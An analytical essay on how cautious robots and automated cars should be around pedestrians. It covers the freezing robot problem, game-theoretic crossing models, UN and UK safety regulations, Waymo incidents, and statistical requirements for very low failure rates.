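In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) call the extreme case the freezing robot problem. Once a scene is complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

One cause is that forecasts become less certain the further ahead they look. Suppose a robot can estimate a person's sideways speed only to within 0.3 m/s. Its prediction of their sideways position could be off by up to 0.3 m after one second and 1.5 m after five. If two people walk towards the robot 3 m apart in a corridor 6 m wide, the areas they might occupy after five seconds can span its full width, although most of the floor will be empty.

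Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that even perfect forecasts would not be enough to solve the problem. If several people are walking shoulder to shoulder, a perfect forecast of their present paths contains no gap, so the robot has to go around them or stop, even though they would have moved apart to let it through.

In the formal argument, the planner knows everyone's path exactly, and the robot can use only the space those paths leave free. In a fixed area, each extra person leaves less free space, so the best plan gets worse as the crowd grows. Uncertainty can only make it worse still, because more of the space looks occupied. People get through such crowds because everyone adjusts a little to make room.

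In this argument, people's paths are fixed whatever the robot does. A forecast of how people would respond to each of the robot's plans would include the gap they would make for it, so the mistake is to forecast their paths without considering the robot. The argument is also about crowds, but a car can freeze beside a single child at the kerb. A model of how people make room would help there only if the child could be relied on to behave as the model predicts.

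### A robot in a university cafeteria

Trautman's planner, interacting Gaussian processes (IGP), predicts the robot's path and everyone else's together. It begins with a separate forecast for each of them. For every pair at every moment, it then multiplies the probability of a combination of paths by

1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if both would be in the same place, 0.40 if they are h apart and 0.99 at three times that distance. In the most probable combination, everyone bends their path slightly, and the robot carries out its own part.

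Trautman considered predicting how people respond to a path the robot has already chosen, as Sadigh and colleagues' planner does. He rejected this approach for crowds because a robot that planned as if everyone would give way would be obnoxious and possibly dangerous.

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the planner for about three months in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. A wheeled robot in a sun hat had to cross 6 m of floor among customers who had been given no instructions. An operator stopped the robot if it came within 1 m of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding the other. The researchers completed 488 of about 800 attempted runs.

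The table shows how often each planner was unsafe. The last column uses the published counts to estimate how often each would have been unsafe at the crowd densities in the first planner's tests.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe at the same densities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate forecast for each person | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| IGP | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| IGP with several possible goals | 108 | 19% | 32% |

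Trautman and colleagues report that the best planner was more than three times as safe as the one with separate forecasts. But they ran it more often in thin crowds, and adjusting for this reduces the advantage to about two to one. Few of its runs were in dense crowds, so the adjusted figures are rough. They still support the view that a robot does better when it expects people to make room.

Caution also made the first planner less safe. It planned as if nobody could see the robot, so it crept along the walls to keep out of people's way, but its movements were too imprecise to avoid hitting the walls. A fourth planner only drove straight ahead and slowed down or stopped when a collision looked possible. It was always safe, but above 0.55 people per square metre it stopped moving forward entirely. Human operators steered the robot by remote control in 85 runs, all of them safe, and did better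 than every planner at every density.

A later method, *Frozone*, also reduced freezing. It predicts where a robot is likely to get stuck or obstruct people, and steers it away in advance. Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) report that in challenging scenarios it led to over 80% less freezing and success rates up to 50% higher than with earlier methods. This approach suits a robot that can choose another route across a room, but a car usually has to stay in its lane.

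Lo and colleagues measured the delay that caution causes in simulated crossings with four agents. A planner that always assumed the worst lost 4.95 seconds compared with driving straight to the goal. Their own planner, which assumes the worst only at critical points, lost 3.22 seconds. A third planner, which expected cooperation and checked for collisions only as it moved, lost 3.35 seconds, about the same given that there were only 20 trials. Without that check, it would have collided in 70% of the trials. Most of the time saved therefore came from not assuming the worst at every step, but a check against the worst case was still necessary.

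### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping to protect a person in front of an automated car can endanger the people behind it. Suppose a driver follows the car at 50 km/h, 10 m behind, and needs one second to react. If the automated car suddenly brakes at 6 m/s² and the driver then brakes just as hard, the driver hits it while travelling 22 km/h faster than the automated car. If the automated car slows at 2 m/s² instead, and the driver still brakes at 6 m/s², the gap shrinks by only 1.5 m and the cars don't collide.

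Under RSS, the driver would be responsible for leaving too short a gap, but assigning blame does not prevent the injury. The car can reduce the danger by slowing down early and gently, which is an argument for some robustness before anything surprising happens.

A stopped robot can also confuse people. Trautman and colleagues observed that people could not easily tell whether a stationary robot was switched off or waiting for them. Their own robot turned on the spot when it was blocked, as it searched for a way through, which made its intention easier to read. At the kerb, a pedestrian who sees a car hesitate may wait for it to go while the car waits for them. If both then set off together, the delay has created a risk of collision.

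If two cars stopped for each other on a real street, as some did in the Tartu simulations, they would also block the traffic behind them.

### The crossing game

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to study what happens when pedestrians know that a car will yield. Its model is based on chicken, a game in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

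The payoffs below are illustrative. Each cell gives the pedestrian's result, then the car's, in seconds gained or lost. Waiting means losing 5 seconds, and a collision is as bad as losing C seconds.

| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian steps out** | 0, −5 | −C, −C |
| **Pedestrian waits** | −5, −5 | −5, 0 |

If the car always yields, stepping out saves the pedestrian 5 seconds. If it always keeps going, they do better to wait. When the car keeps going with probability q, stepping out costs qC on average, so it pays only if

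q < 5/C

If a collision is as bad as losing a million seconds, waiting is the better choice whenever the chance that the car keeps going is more than 1 in 200,000.

Millard-Ball (2016) argues in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* that pedestrians usually yield to cars, even where they have the right of way, because the driver may be drunk or inattentive. An automated car removes this risk if it can see far enough and is moving slowly enough to brake in time. The worst-case speed limit at the kerb has the same effect, so the rule that protects pedestrians also lets them safely force the car to stop.

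*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) models a cyclist who should dismount at a pedestrian crossing. With the payoffs chosen for the model, the cyclist always rides across in front of an automated car, but only 6% of the time in front of a human driver. In the paper's simulation, collisions still become rarer as the share of automated cars grows, because these cars always stop. The model therefore predicts that bolder behaviour will cause delays but no additional deaths.

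If 12 people per kilometre step out in front of an automated car and each delays it by 5 seconds, its average speed falls from 50 to 27 km/h. Millard-Ball expects slower cars in dense city centres but does not treat this only as a problem. Cities could put up fences and enforce jaywalking rules, or redesign streets around pedestrians. Where pedestrians already have priority, those who step out are using a right that human drivers often deny them, not exploiting the car's caution.

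### What people did in front of real robots

The crossing game assumes that everyone takes whatever advantage they can. Lo and colleagues saw more varied behaviour when they watched people pass a robot in a public atrium. Some cooperated with it, some kept far away, and others refused to yield and passed close in front of it.

When the researchers simulated these types, an aggressive pedestrian delayed their robot by 1.60 seconds and a cooperative one by 0.66 seconds. The robot had to slow to its safety speed in 74% of encounters with the aggressive type and 21% with the cooperative type. They don't report how common each type was in the atrium, so the average delay is unknown.

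The cafeteria crowd's behavior is some evidence that people don't generally exploit a robot's caution, since the cooperative planner depended on people making room and many of them did. One customer deliberately stayed in front of the robot as it turned to look for a path. Trautman and colleagues describe this as funny, and it looks more like curiosity than an attempt to save time. But people who meet a slow robot at lunch have little to gain by forcing it to stop. A pedestrian who is late for work and meets automated cars every day has more reason to learn when they will yield.

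A more direct test comes from Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*. They call it the first demonstration with a real automated vehicle and human subjects of a method that sometimes refuses to yield. The method, Sequential Chicken, divides each path into squares. At every turn, the pedestrian and the vehicle choose at the same time whether to advance one square or two. If they are y and x squares from the collision point, the value of their position is that of a game with four possible outcomes:

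v(y−1, x−1), v(y−1, x−2), v(y−2, x−1), v(y−2, x−2)

The planner solves these games backwards from the collision point. In the solution, both players choose at random, and the probability of slowing down at each turn rises towards one half as they get closer, so neither is ever certain to yield. Once only one player slows down, the other goes first.

In the experiment, 27 people each made 20 crossings in front of a small one-passenger vehicle. For safety, it moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, and the pedestrians had to take small steps, which slowed them about as much. A passenger could stop the vehicle at any moment. Soni and Fox set the vehicle to treat a collision as a loss of 100 seconds.

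The researchers recorded 572 moments at which a pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to collide. Pedestrians went first in 57% of these conflicts and the vehicle in 43%. To create as many close contests as possible, the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer after each win by the pedestrian and farther away after each loss, so these percentages don't measure how often people exploit a vehicle. The trial also didn't include a vehicle that always yielded, so it cannot show that refusing to yield changed anyone's behaviour.

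The model fitted the pedestrians' choices best when it treated a collision as only as bad as a 3-second delay. Soni and Fox suggest that people were also avoiding invasions of their personal space, which carry a smaller penalty but happen more often. The safety measures could also explain the low figure, since the vehicle moved very slowly and someone was ready to stop it.

The passenger made three emergency stops. The participants involved all said they had been deliberately testing the person at the switch and would have been less aggressive without this protection. Three cases are little evidence of how common such behaviour is, but it is what the crossing game predicts when people know that something will stop the vehicle.

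### Small threats, signals and fines

The argument for sometimes refusing to yield is that pedestrians will otherwise always go first. In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) found that if position is the only signal, the best strategies for both sides must include some chance of a collision. This chance need not be small. In one equilibrium of the crossing game in *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024), the vehicle keeps its speed with probability 1/4 and the pedestrian crosses with probability 1/2, so both go ahead in one encounter out of eight.

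Fox and colleagues suggest other forms of signalling to reduce the chance of a collision. A car could use lights, or slow down early enough to make its intention obvious. Signals should help when both sides are waiting because neither knows who will go first. They are much less useful against someone who wants to exploit the car. That person knows they can cross when a light shows that the car is stopping, and a light that means "I am going first" works only while people believe it.

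A fine changes the pedestrian's payoff without endangering anyone. Michieli and Badia propose one for crossing out of turn, and in their revised game the cyclist waits and the car goes. But they also raise the payoff for waiting. In the original game, the cyclist gets 20 for riding in front of an automated car that stops and 3 if both stop. A fine of 15 reduces the 20 to 5, so riding would still be better if they had left the payoff for waiting unchanged. They also assume that the cyclist is always fined. If the police caught one cyclist in ten, the expected fine would be 1.5.

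### Whether a robot may threaten to hit someone

To keep its threat credible, a car would occasionally have to drive into a person it could have avoided. If it did so with a probability of 1 in 200,000, the threshold in the crossing game when a collision counts as a loss of a million seconds, anyone who weighed the risk would wait. But some pedestrians would step out anyway, because they are children or have not seen the car. If 1% did, a fleet that met a million pedestrians a day would hit one of these people, whom the threat could not influence, about every 20 days.

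The threat could be smaller if people valued their safety more highly, but then almost nobody would see it carried out, so the company would have to announce that its cars sometimes deliberately don't brake. Few people would accept this, and there seems to be little reason they should.

Defenders of such a threat can reply that human drivers already pose one. Pedestrians wait partly because drivers make mistakes and sometimes hit people who step out. But automated cars are supposed to correct these mistakes, and programming them back in would make the harm deliberate. A stronger reply is that if pedestrians made automated cars too slow to use, more people would drive themselves, and more would die. This could be true, but defenders would first need evidence that exploitation is severe and that milder measures don't work.

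Soni and Fox's idea of personal space suggests a milder threat, in which a vehicle discourages people by coming uncomfortably close at a speed that would not hurt them. This is much easier to defend than a real chance of a collision, although it would probably most affect people who are frail or cannot see well. A car could also bluff by approaching as if it would not stop, while always keeping enough distance to stop. The bluff would work only until people tested it, as three of Soni and Fox's participants did.

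The most defensible way for the car to be assertive is to take its turn without threatening anyone. It would not stop just because someone was standing at the kerb, but it would drive slowly enough to stop if they stepped out, and it would always brake if they did. Some pedestrians would take advantage of this, and the time the car lost would depend on how many did.

### Evidence that could set the limit

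A robotaxi company could measure this by comparing two policies on the same streets. One group of cars would stop for anyone at the kerb, while the other would take turns as described above, with the same ability to stop. If 10% of pedestrians stepped out in front of one group and 15% in front of the other, about 700 encounters with each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

The comparison should run for months, because people have to learn how the cars behave before they can exploit it. It should also include human-driven cars, since pedestrians step out in front of those too. Researchers would need to record children separately, and count hard braking by the drivers behind as well as near misses with pedestrians. If they counted only the near misses, a policy could look safe while shifting the danger to the people behind.

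If people rarely took advantage of cars that always stopped, a city would not need a deterrent, and the traffic behind would limit how cautious the cars could be. If stepping out in front of them became common but added only a few seconds to each trip, a city might reasonably accept the delay. Fines or changes to the street would be worth testing where the delays were long or rear-end collisions increased.

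## What safety requirements follow

How cautious a car should be also depends on what counts as safe enough. In the kerb example, the penalty is 1 for a collision and 0.2 for slowing down, so the planner treats one collision as equivalent to five delays. A racing team can accept this trade because everyone chose to enter the race and only the cars are at risk. A pedestrian has usually not agreed to it and gains nothing from the time the car saves.

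Raising the penalty for a collision makes the planner accept less risk for the same time saved, but it will still accept more risk to save more time. If a collision counts as a million delays, the planner accepts a one-in-a-million risk of collision to avoid one delay, and ten times that risk to avoid a delay ten times as long. With a safety constraint, the planner first discards every plan whose risk is above a limit, however much time the plan would save, and then chooses the best of the rest. The designer has to decide which human behaviour the limit covers and how often the robot may fail.

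### The competent and careful driver

Road regulators usually settle both points by comparing the car with a good human driver. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) does this for systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h. Such a system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". According to the UN treaty record, the regulation came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, and amendments continued into 2026.

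The regulation applies only to roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, so it does not cover the car at the kerb. But it quantifies foreseeable behaviour. The table shows four requirements from the version that took effect in January 2023.

| Other road user | Behaviour the car must be safe against |
|---|---|
| Car ahead | Brakes as hard as it can, unless it has just cut in too closely |
| Slower car cutting in | Moves sideways in view for at least 0.72 s and leaves a time to collision of more than v/12 + 0.35 s |
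| Pedestrian on the road | Walks across in full view at up to 5 km/h, while the car travels at up to 60 km/h |
| Unseen car in the next lane | Is just beyond the range of the rear sensors and 30 km/h over the speed limit (at most 160 km/h) |

The regulation requires a car to cope with the worst case, in which the car ahead brakes fully, whereas RSS lets it assume that the driver in front will brake no harder than is reasonable. At 60 km/h, the regulation requires a gap of 26.7 metres. If the car reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² while the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s², it needs only about 18 metres.

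For a car that cuts in, v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula allows 0.35 seconds of delay, followed by braking at 6 m/s². With a difference of 10 m/s, the time to collision must be more than 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. If someone cuts in closer than that, the car behind has to reduce the danger but may still hit them.

The pedestrian requirement is less demanding than it looks. From 60 km/h, a car that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² stops in 31.5 metres. Without braking, it would cover that distance in 1.9 seconds, in which time a pedestrian at 5 km/h walks 2.6 metres. The car can therefore meet the requirement even if it reacts only when the pedestrian is 2.6 metres from the middle of its path, which is less than a metre outside a lane 3.5 metres wide. The regulation also calls for anticipatory behaviour around pedestrians, but sets no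 numerical threshold for it. The numerical requirement does not cover the child who runs at 4 m/s, almost three times the maximum speed to which it applies.

The rule for unseen cars requires more caution than most planners in this field do. Before changing lanes, the car must assume that someone is approaching just out of sight and breaking the speed limit. At 100 km/h on a road with a limit of 130, it must allow for a car behind it at 160 km/h. The rule assumes that the other driver starts braking at 3 m/s² after 0.4 seconds, and requires the gap never to be shorter than the distance the automated car travels in one second. The rear sensors therefore need a range of about 81 metres. RSS, by contrast, lets a car assume that no child will run out from behind a parked vehicle. The lane-change rule still relies on the driver behind to brake, but only gently.

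The regulation compares the car with a simulated driver to determine which other collisions are preventable. This driver notices a car cutting in once that car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, then judges the risk and brakes. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* examines the two models the regulation offers for this comparison in motorway driving. The comparison sets a minimum, since the United Nations expects automated cars to prevent some collisions that the simulated driver could not. The original version of the regulation, which Lexploria reproduces, also used a similar comparison for conditions without a numerical rule.

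A robust planner must stay safe under any behaviour within these limits, however unlikely. The car must keep the gap even if the ambiguity set gives full braking a probability of at most 0.001. Outside the limits, the regulation only requires the car to avoid unreasonable risk, so the planner can rely more on probabilities.

### What British law adds

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers ordinary streets as well. A vehicle passes the self-driving test if it can travel "safely and legally" without a human driver, and whether it passes may depend on the location and circumstances of the journey. A car could therefore pass on a motorway and fail outside a school. Similarly, a nominal distribution based on all pedestrians in a city may be the wrong starting point for one street's ambiguity set.

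The Act leaves the details to a Statement of Safety Principles, which the government must take into account when it assesses a vehicle. According to the UK Government's *Explanatory Notes* (2024), the aim is for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The law firm SHMA quotes a further condition from section 2, that road safety in Great Britain must be better with automated vehicles than it would otherwise be.

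A car could satisfy one condition without the other. If automated cars drove as well as careful people but replaced train journeys, traffic would increase and deaths might rise. Deaths might fall even if the cars made many mistakes that no careful driver would make, provided they never drove drunk. An undated official copy of the Act marks the relevant part as "prospective", which means not yet in force.

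### The new UN regulation

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum voted for a regulation on fully automated driving. As of October 2026, the regulation is not in force, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) and The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported the vote as the adoption of global rules. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to its 1958 vehicle agreement six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted and enter into force unless more than a fifth of them object. The Korea Herald reports that there are 62 parties, so 13 objections would stop it. A UN official expects the regulation to enter into force in January 2027.

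The forum also approved the same rules under a 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, Canada and China. Each country must still put the rules into its own law or give notice that it cannot, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

The new rules still compare the system with a human driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* gives their central principle as no unreasonable risk and safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful driver. But they depend less on fixed tests than Regulation 157 does. The session reports accompanying GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* describe rules that rely mainly on the manufacturer's safety management, a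 documented argument that the system is safe, and monitoring once the cars are on the road.

Manufacturers would also have considerable freedom to define the careful driver. The proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let them use a reference driver, a description of good behaviour or a combination, with no approach ranked above the others. They would have to explain their choice and allow for national differences. A company could therefore present an ambiguity set as part of its argument, but would have to justify the listed behaviours, the measure of distance and the radius. How to assess the careful driver is still on the agenda for a UN working group in December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary.

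This flexibility suits a fast-changing technology, but it also means that two manufacturers could both claim to match a careful driver while planning for very different pedestrian behavior. Regulation 157 is narrower, but anyone can calculate its requirements.

### What industry standards leave open

Three industry standards deal with foreseeable behaviour more directly. IEEE 2846, published in 2022, lists the assumptions that a safety model for automated driving should make about other road users, such as how fast they may move and how hard they may brake. It does not prescribe the values, so designers of a robust planner know which kinds of behaviour to include but must still decide how extreme each may be. That decision is often the one that matters, as it was for the running child at the kerb.

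ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working camera failing to recognize a person in an unusual costume. Developers following the standard reduce the risk from known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones. A chi-squared or KL ambiguity set can help only with the known situations. A Wasserstein set over positions also covers behaviour that nobody has identified, so it fits the standard better.

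The separation rule for industrial robots in ISO 10218 depends least on probabilities, because it applies however unlikely a person is to step closer. A robust planner can still order the robot's tasks so that it stops less often.

### A model of an attentive driver

Comparing a car with a careful driver after a collision requires an estimate of when that driver would have reacted. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, has developed a reference model for this purpose. The model represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict, which is a more demanding standard than the average driver.

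In Waymo's model, a driver's reaction time varies with how quickly surprising evidence accumulates. The driver starts with an expectation, such as that the car in the next lane will stay there, and responds once there is enough evidence against it. This evidence builds up slowly if the car drifts towards the line and almost at once if it swerves, so the driver takes longer to respond after the first sign of a slow drift than after the first sign of a swerve. Model confidence also responds to surprise, but it changes how the robot drives, whereas Waymo's model provides a standard for judging the robot's driving afterwards.

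On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at drop-off time. According to NHTSA, the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

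These are the company's own figures, but they allow a rough check of what the comparison depends on. If the car and the model driver both brake at 6 m/s², the driver starts braking about 0.35 seconds after the car. The result is sensitive to this delay, since a model driver who reacted 0.2 seconds sooner would have hit the child at about 10 mph.

The comparison also gives the human driver the same initial speed as the car. If the car took 0.5 seconds to react, it must have been about 8 metres from the child when the child came into view, and it would have stopped just in time from 16 mph. Even the model driver, who reacts more slowly, would have avoided the collision from 13 mph. A driver who expected children to appear between parked cars might well have driven that slowly.

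Waymo's comparison may therefore be right about reactions and still not answer the main question, which is whether the car was cautious enough given the school and the children nearby. NHTSA opened an investigation into that question. A standard based only on response time is not enough, because it doesn't measure whether the car slowed down before there was anything to respond to, as a careful driver would.

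### The school-bus recall

NHTSA had already opened another investigation of Waymo in October 2025, after a video showed one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. In December, Waymo filed a recall of about 3,000 vehicles to correct the software. The district said violations had continued after an earlier update.

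To avoid these violations, the cars had to recognize that a stopped bus with its warning signals on requires them to wait, even if no child is visible. A better forecast of pedestrians would not necessarily have been enough. A planner that looks only for people would start protecting a child only when the child appeared from behind the bus. The traffic rule protects the child earlier and does not depend on a probability.

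The cases also show why a fleet differs from the same number of human drivers. Because the cars share software, an error in applying the rule for school buses can occur in thousands of them on the same morning, whereas one person's misunderstanding affects only one car. Counting collisions would not have revealed the problem, since the reported violations involved no injuries.

### How many encounters it takes

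A limit of 1% per encounter sounds strict, but it allows 10 failures in 1,000 encounters. A delivery robot that passes 200 people a day could fail twice a day and still comply. To show that the failure rate is below p with 95% confidence, a company needs enough failure-free encounters n that

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or approximately n ≥ 3/p

The table applies this to several limits.

| Highest failure rate | Failures allowed per million encounters | Failure-free encounters needed |
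|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 29 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | about 3 million |
| 1 in 440 million | 0.002 | about 1.3 billion |

The last row is a rough comparison with human drivers. NHTSA counted 7,314 pedestrians killed on US roads in 2023, or about one for every 440 million miles driven. If a car passes one pedestrian per mile on average, that is one death per 440 million encounters. This assumption could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but the rate would still be far below 1%.

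The limits in the research are much higher. Fisac and colleagues allowed their drone a 1% collision probability, and Börve and colleagues allowed 10% in their road-crossing simulation. Börve and colleagues counted any approach within 3 metres as a violation, so most of their violations would not be collisions, and few collisions with a small drone would kill anyone. But even if only one failure in 1,000 led to a death, a 1% limit would permit one death in 100,000 encounters, which is 4,400 times the estimate for human drivers.

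A large fleet that met a million pedestrians a day would reach three million encounters in three days, but would need more than three and a half years to reach 1.3 billion. A system with a true failure rate of exactly one in a million has only a 5% chance of completing three million encounters without a failure, while a system with a rate of one in ten million has about a 74% chance. A single failure raises the requirement from 3 million encounters to about 4.7 million.

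These calculations assume that encounters are independent and that neither the software nor people's behaviour changes. The school-bus cases violate the first assumption, and every substantial software update violates the second. The calculations also treat all pedestrians alike. If 5% of them are children, testing the same limit separately for children takes about 60 million pedestrian encounters.

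An ambiguity set based on the same data cannot easily support such limits either. Suppose a million pedestrians have waited at the kerb and none has stepped out. With the total variation radius from Schuurmans and Patrinos, the worst-case probability of stepping out is still about 0.15%, or 1,500 times one in a million. The exchanged KL divergence does better, but it needed tens of millions of observations in the earlier example. A planner that has to meet a limit of one in a million today needs a method other than shrinking the radius.

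### Average harm as the standard

One alternative is to ignore individual situations and ask whether automated cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do, and the argument for it is strong. NHTSA counted 40,901 deaths on US roads in 2023. If automated cars had half the average death rate and replaced a tenth of all driving, they would save about 2,000 lives a year. A regulator who kept them off the road because they handled one rare situation worse than a careful driver would have to accept those deaths.

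Average harm also measures what people ultimately care about. A car can follow every rule of a formal model and still hit someone, as a car following RSS may do when another driver brakes harder than the model assumes. Injury statistics include these collisions whether or not anyone foresaw them.

An average doesn't show who is harmed. Suppose human drivers on certain roads kill 95 adults and 5 children, and automated cars on the same roads would kill 45 adults and 10 children. Total deaths fall by 45%, but deaths among children double. The parents of those children might reasonably reject the claim that the cars are safer. When the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales considered the standard for British law, they discussed in their report both equity in the distribution of risk and the option of requiring automated cars to be safer than the average human driver.

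The average driver is also a weak standard because the average includes people who are drunk, speeding or asleep. A car could beat it and still do badly in situations that a sober driver handles easily. Some respondents to the Law Commissions thought even the standard of a competent and careful driver was too low. Deaths are also so rare that comparing a car with the average driver may take years, and engineers cannot work out from an average what to fix.

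The British combination seems better than either standard alone. Average harm can show whether a country gains from having automated cars at all, but a low average should not excuse a failure that the company could easily have prevented, or a higher risk for people who gain nothing from the cars. The planner's requirements therefore have to be set for particular situations and groups, with average harm as a further check.

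### Three layers and what each assumes

None of the planning methods can meet these requirements alone, because worst-case planning makes the car slow and the data available for robust planning cannot support very low failure rates. The design therefore combines the two approaches and uses a monitor to adjust the bounds.

| Layer | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Distributionally robust planner | Chooses the best plan for ordinary driving | The ambiguity set contains the behaviour that matters, including reactions to the car |
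| Monitor | Widens the bounds when a person or situation is unfamiliar | Danger looks unfamiliar early enough for the car to slow down |
| Worst-case fallback | Rejects any plan that leaves no safe way to stop | People stay within the bounds, the sensors detect them and the brakes work |

The fallback has to check every plan before the car carries it out. If it started only after the monitor raised an alarm, the delay could leave the car too little time to stop.

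If an adult 2 metres outside the lane may walk into it at 2 m/s, the fallback allows the car to pass at up to 22 km/h. The robust planner decides how to reach that speed. Because it allows for a 0.25 probability that the pedestrian steps out, slowing down early and gently makes sense, and this also helps the driver behind. The planner might stop the car if several people were waiting. Errors in its forecast mostly cause delay, because the fallback has already removed the plans that depend on the pedestrian staying at the kerb.

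The monitor checks for signs that the pedestrian's assumed top speed of 2 m/s is too low, such as a child, someone running, or movements to which the forecasting model assigned a low probability. If it raises the top speed to 4 m/s, contact at this distance cannot be ruled out while the car is moving. The fallback then has to limit harm, for example by slowing the car to 1 m/s. From 22 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, this takes about 6 metres. The monitor must therefore warn at least a second before the car would reach the pedestrian's path.

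False alarms are acceptable if they are rare. If a car passes 1,000 pedestrians a day, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of them would slow the car to walking pace ten times a day. If the monitor wrongly flagged 20%, the car would be back to creeping past every pavement, and its operator would be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive. The operator should not be able to do this without repeating the safety tests.

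People the car cannot see are harder to protect. In Santa Monica, the child was behind an SUV, so the monitor had no position from which to calculate a reachable set. The rule for unseen cars in Regulation 157 could be extended to people by assuming that someone may be just out of sight. A child who ran out at 4 m/s from one metre beside the car's path would reach it in 0.25 seconds. A car with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds would not yet have begun to brake, so it would hit the child at the speed at which it was passing the parked vehicle.

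A regulator could set a low speed for places where hidden children are foreseeable, such as a street with double-parked cars outside a school at drop-off time. Few people would want every car to pass every parked vehicle at walking pace, so the rule would involve a judgment about how much harm is acceptable. It is better to make that judgment openly than to leave it inside a company's definition of a careful driver.

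### When the layers fail together

Suppose that the robust planner chooses a plan that would be dangerous without further protection in 1 encounter out of 100. The monitor misses 1 in 100 of these cases, and the fallback fails in 1 in 100 of the cases that remain. If the failures are independent, all three occur together in

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in a million encounters

Suppose the sensors completely miss the person in 1 encounter out of 10,000. In those encounters, the planner has no behaviour to forecast, the monitor has nothing unfamiliar to detect and the fallback calculates no reachable set. The combined failure rate is then at least 1 in 10,000, or 100 times the rate obtained by multiplying the separate failure rates. A larger ambiguity set would not change this figure.

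If the monitor and the planner use the same neural network to forecast what the person will do, both may rely on the same confident but wrong forecast. A monitor trained on different data, or one that compares each forecast with what the person does next, would be less likely to repeat the error. The fallback should have its own sensor where possible, and should treat any person-sized object as something that may move, even if the car has not recognized it as a person.

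The layers can also share a mistaken rule. All three could work as intended while the car illegally drives past a school bus, because no person is in view and every forecast is correct. The car therefore needs a separate check for situations where the law requires it to wait. Because the cars in a fleet share software, the operator must also be able to restrict all of them after one fails seriously, for instance by keeping them away from school buses until it has tested a correction.

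A company that claims a failure rate of one in a million should therefore measure the shared failures first. If the sensors alone must stay below that rate, showing this with 95% confidence requires about 3 million encounters without a missed person. It also requires an independent record of who was present, because a car cannot count the people it failed to detect.
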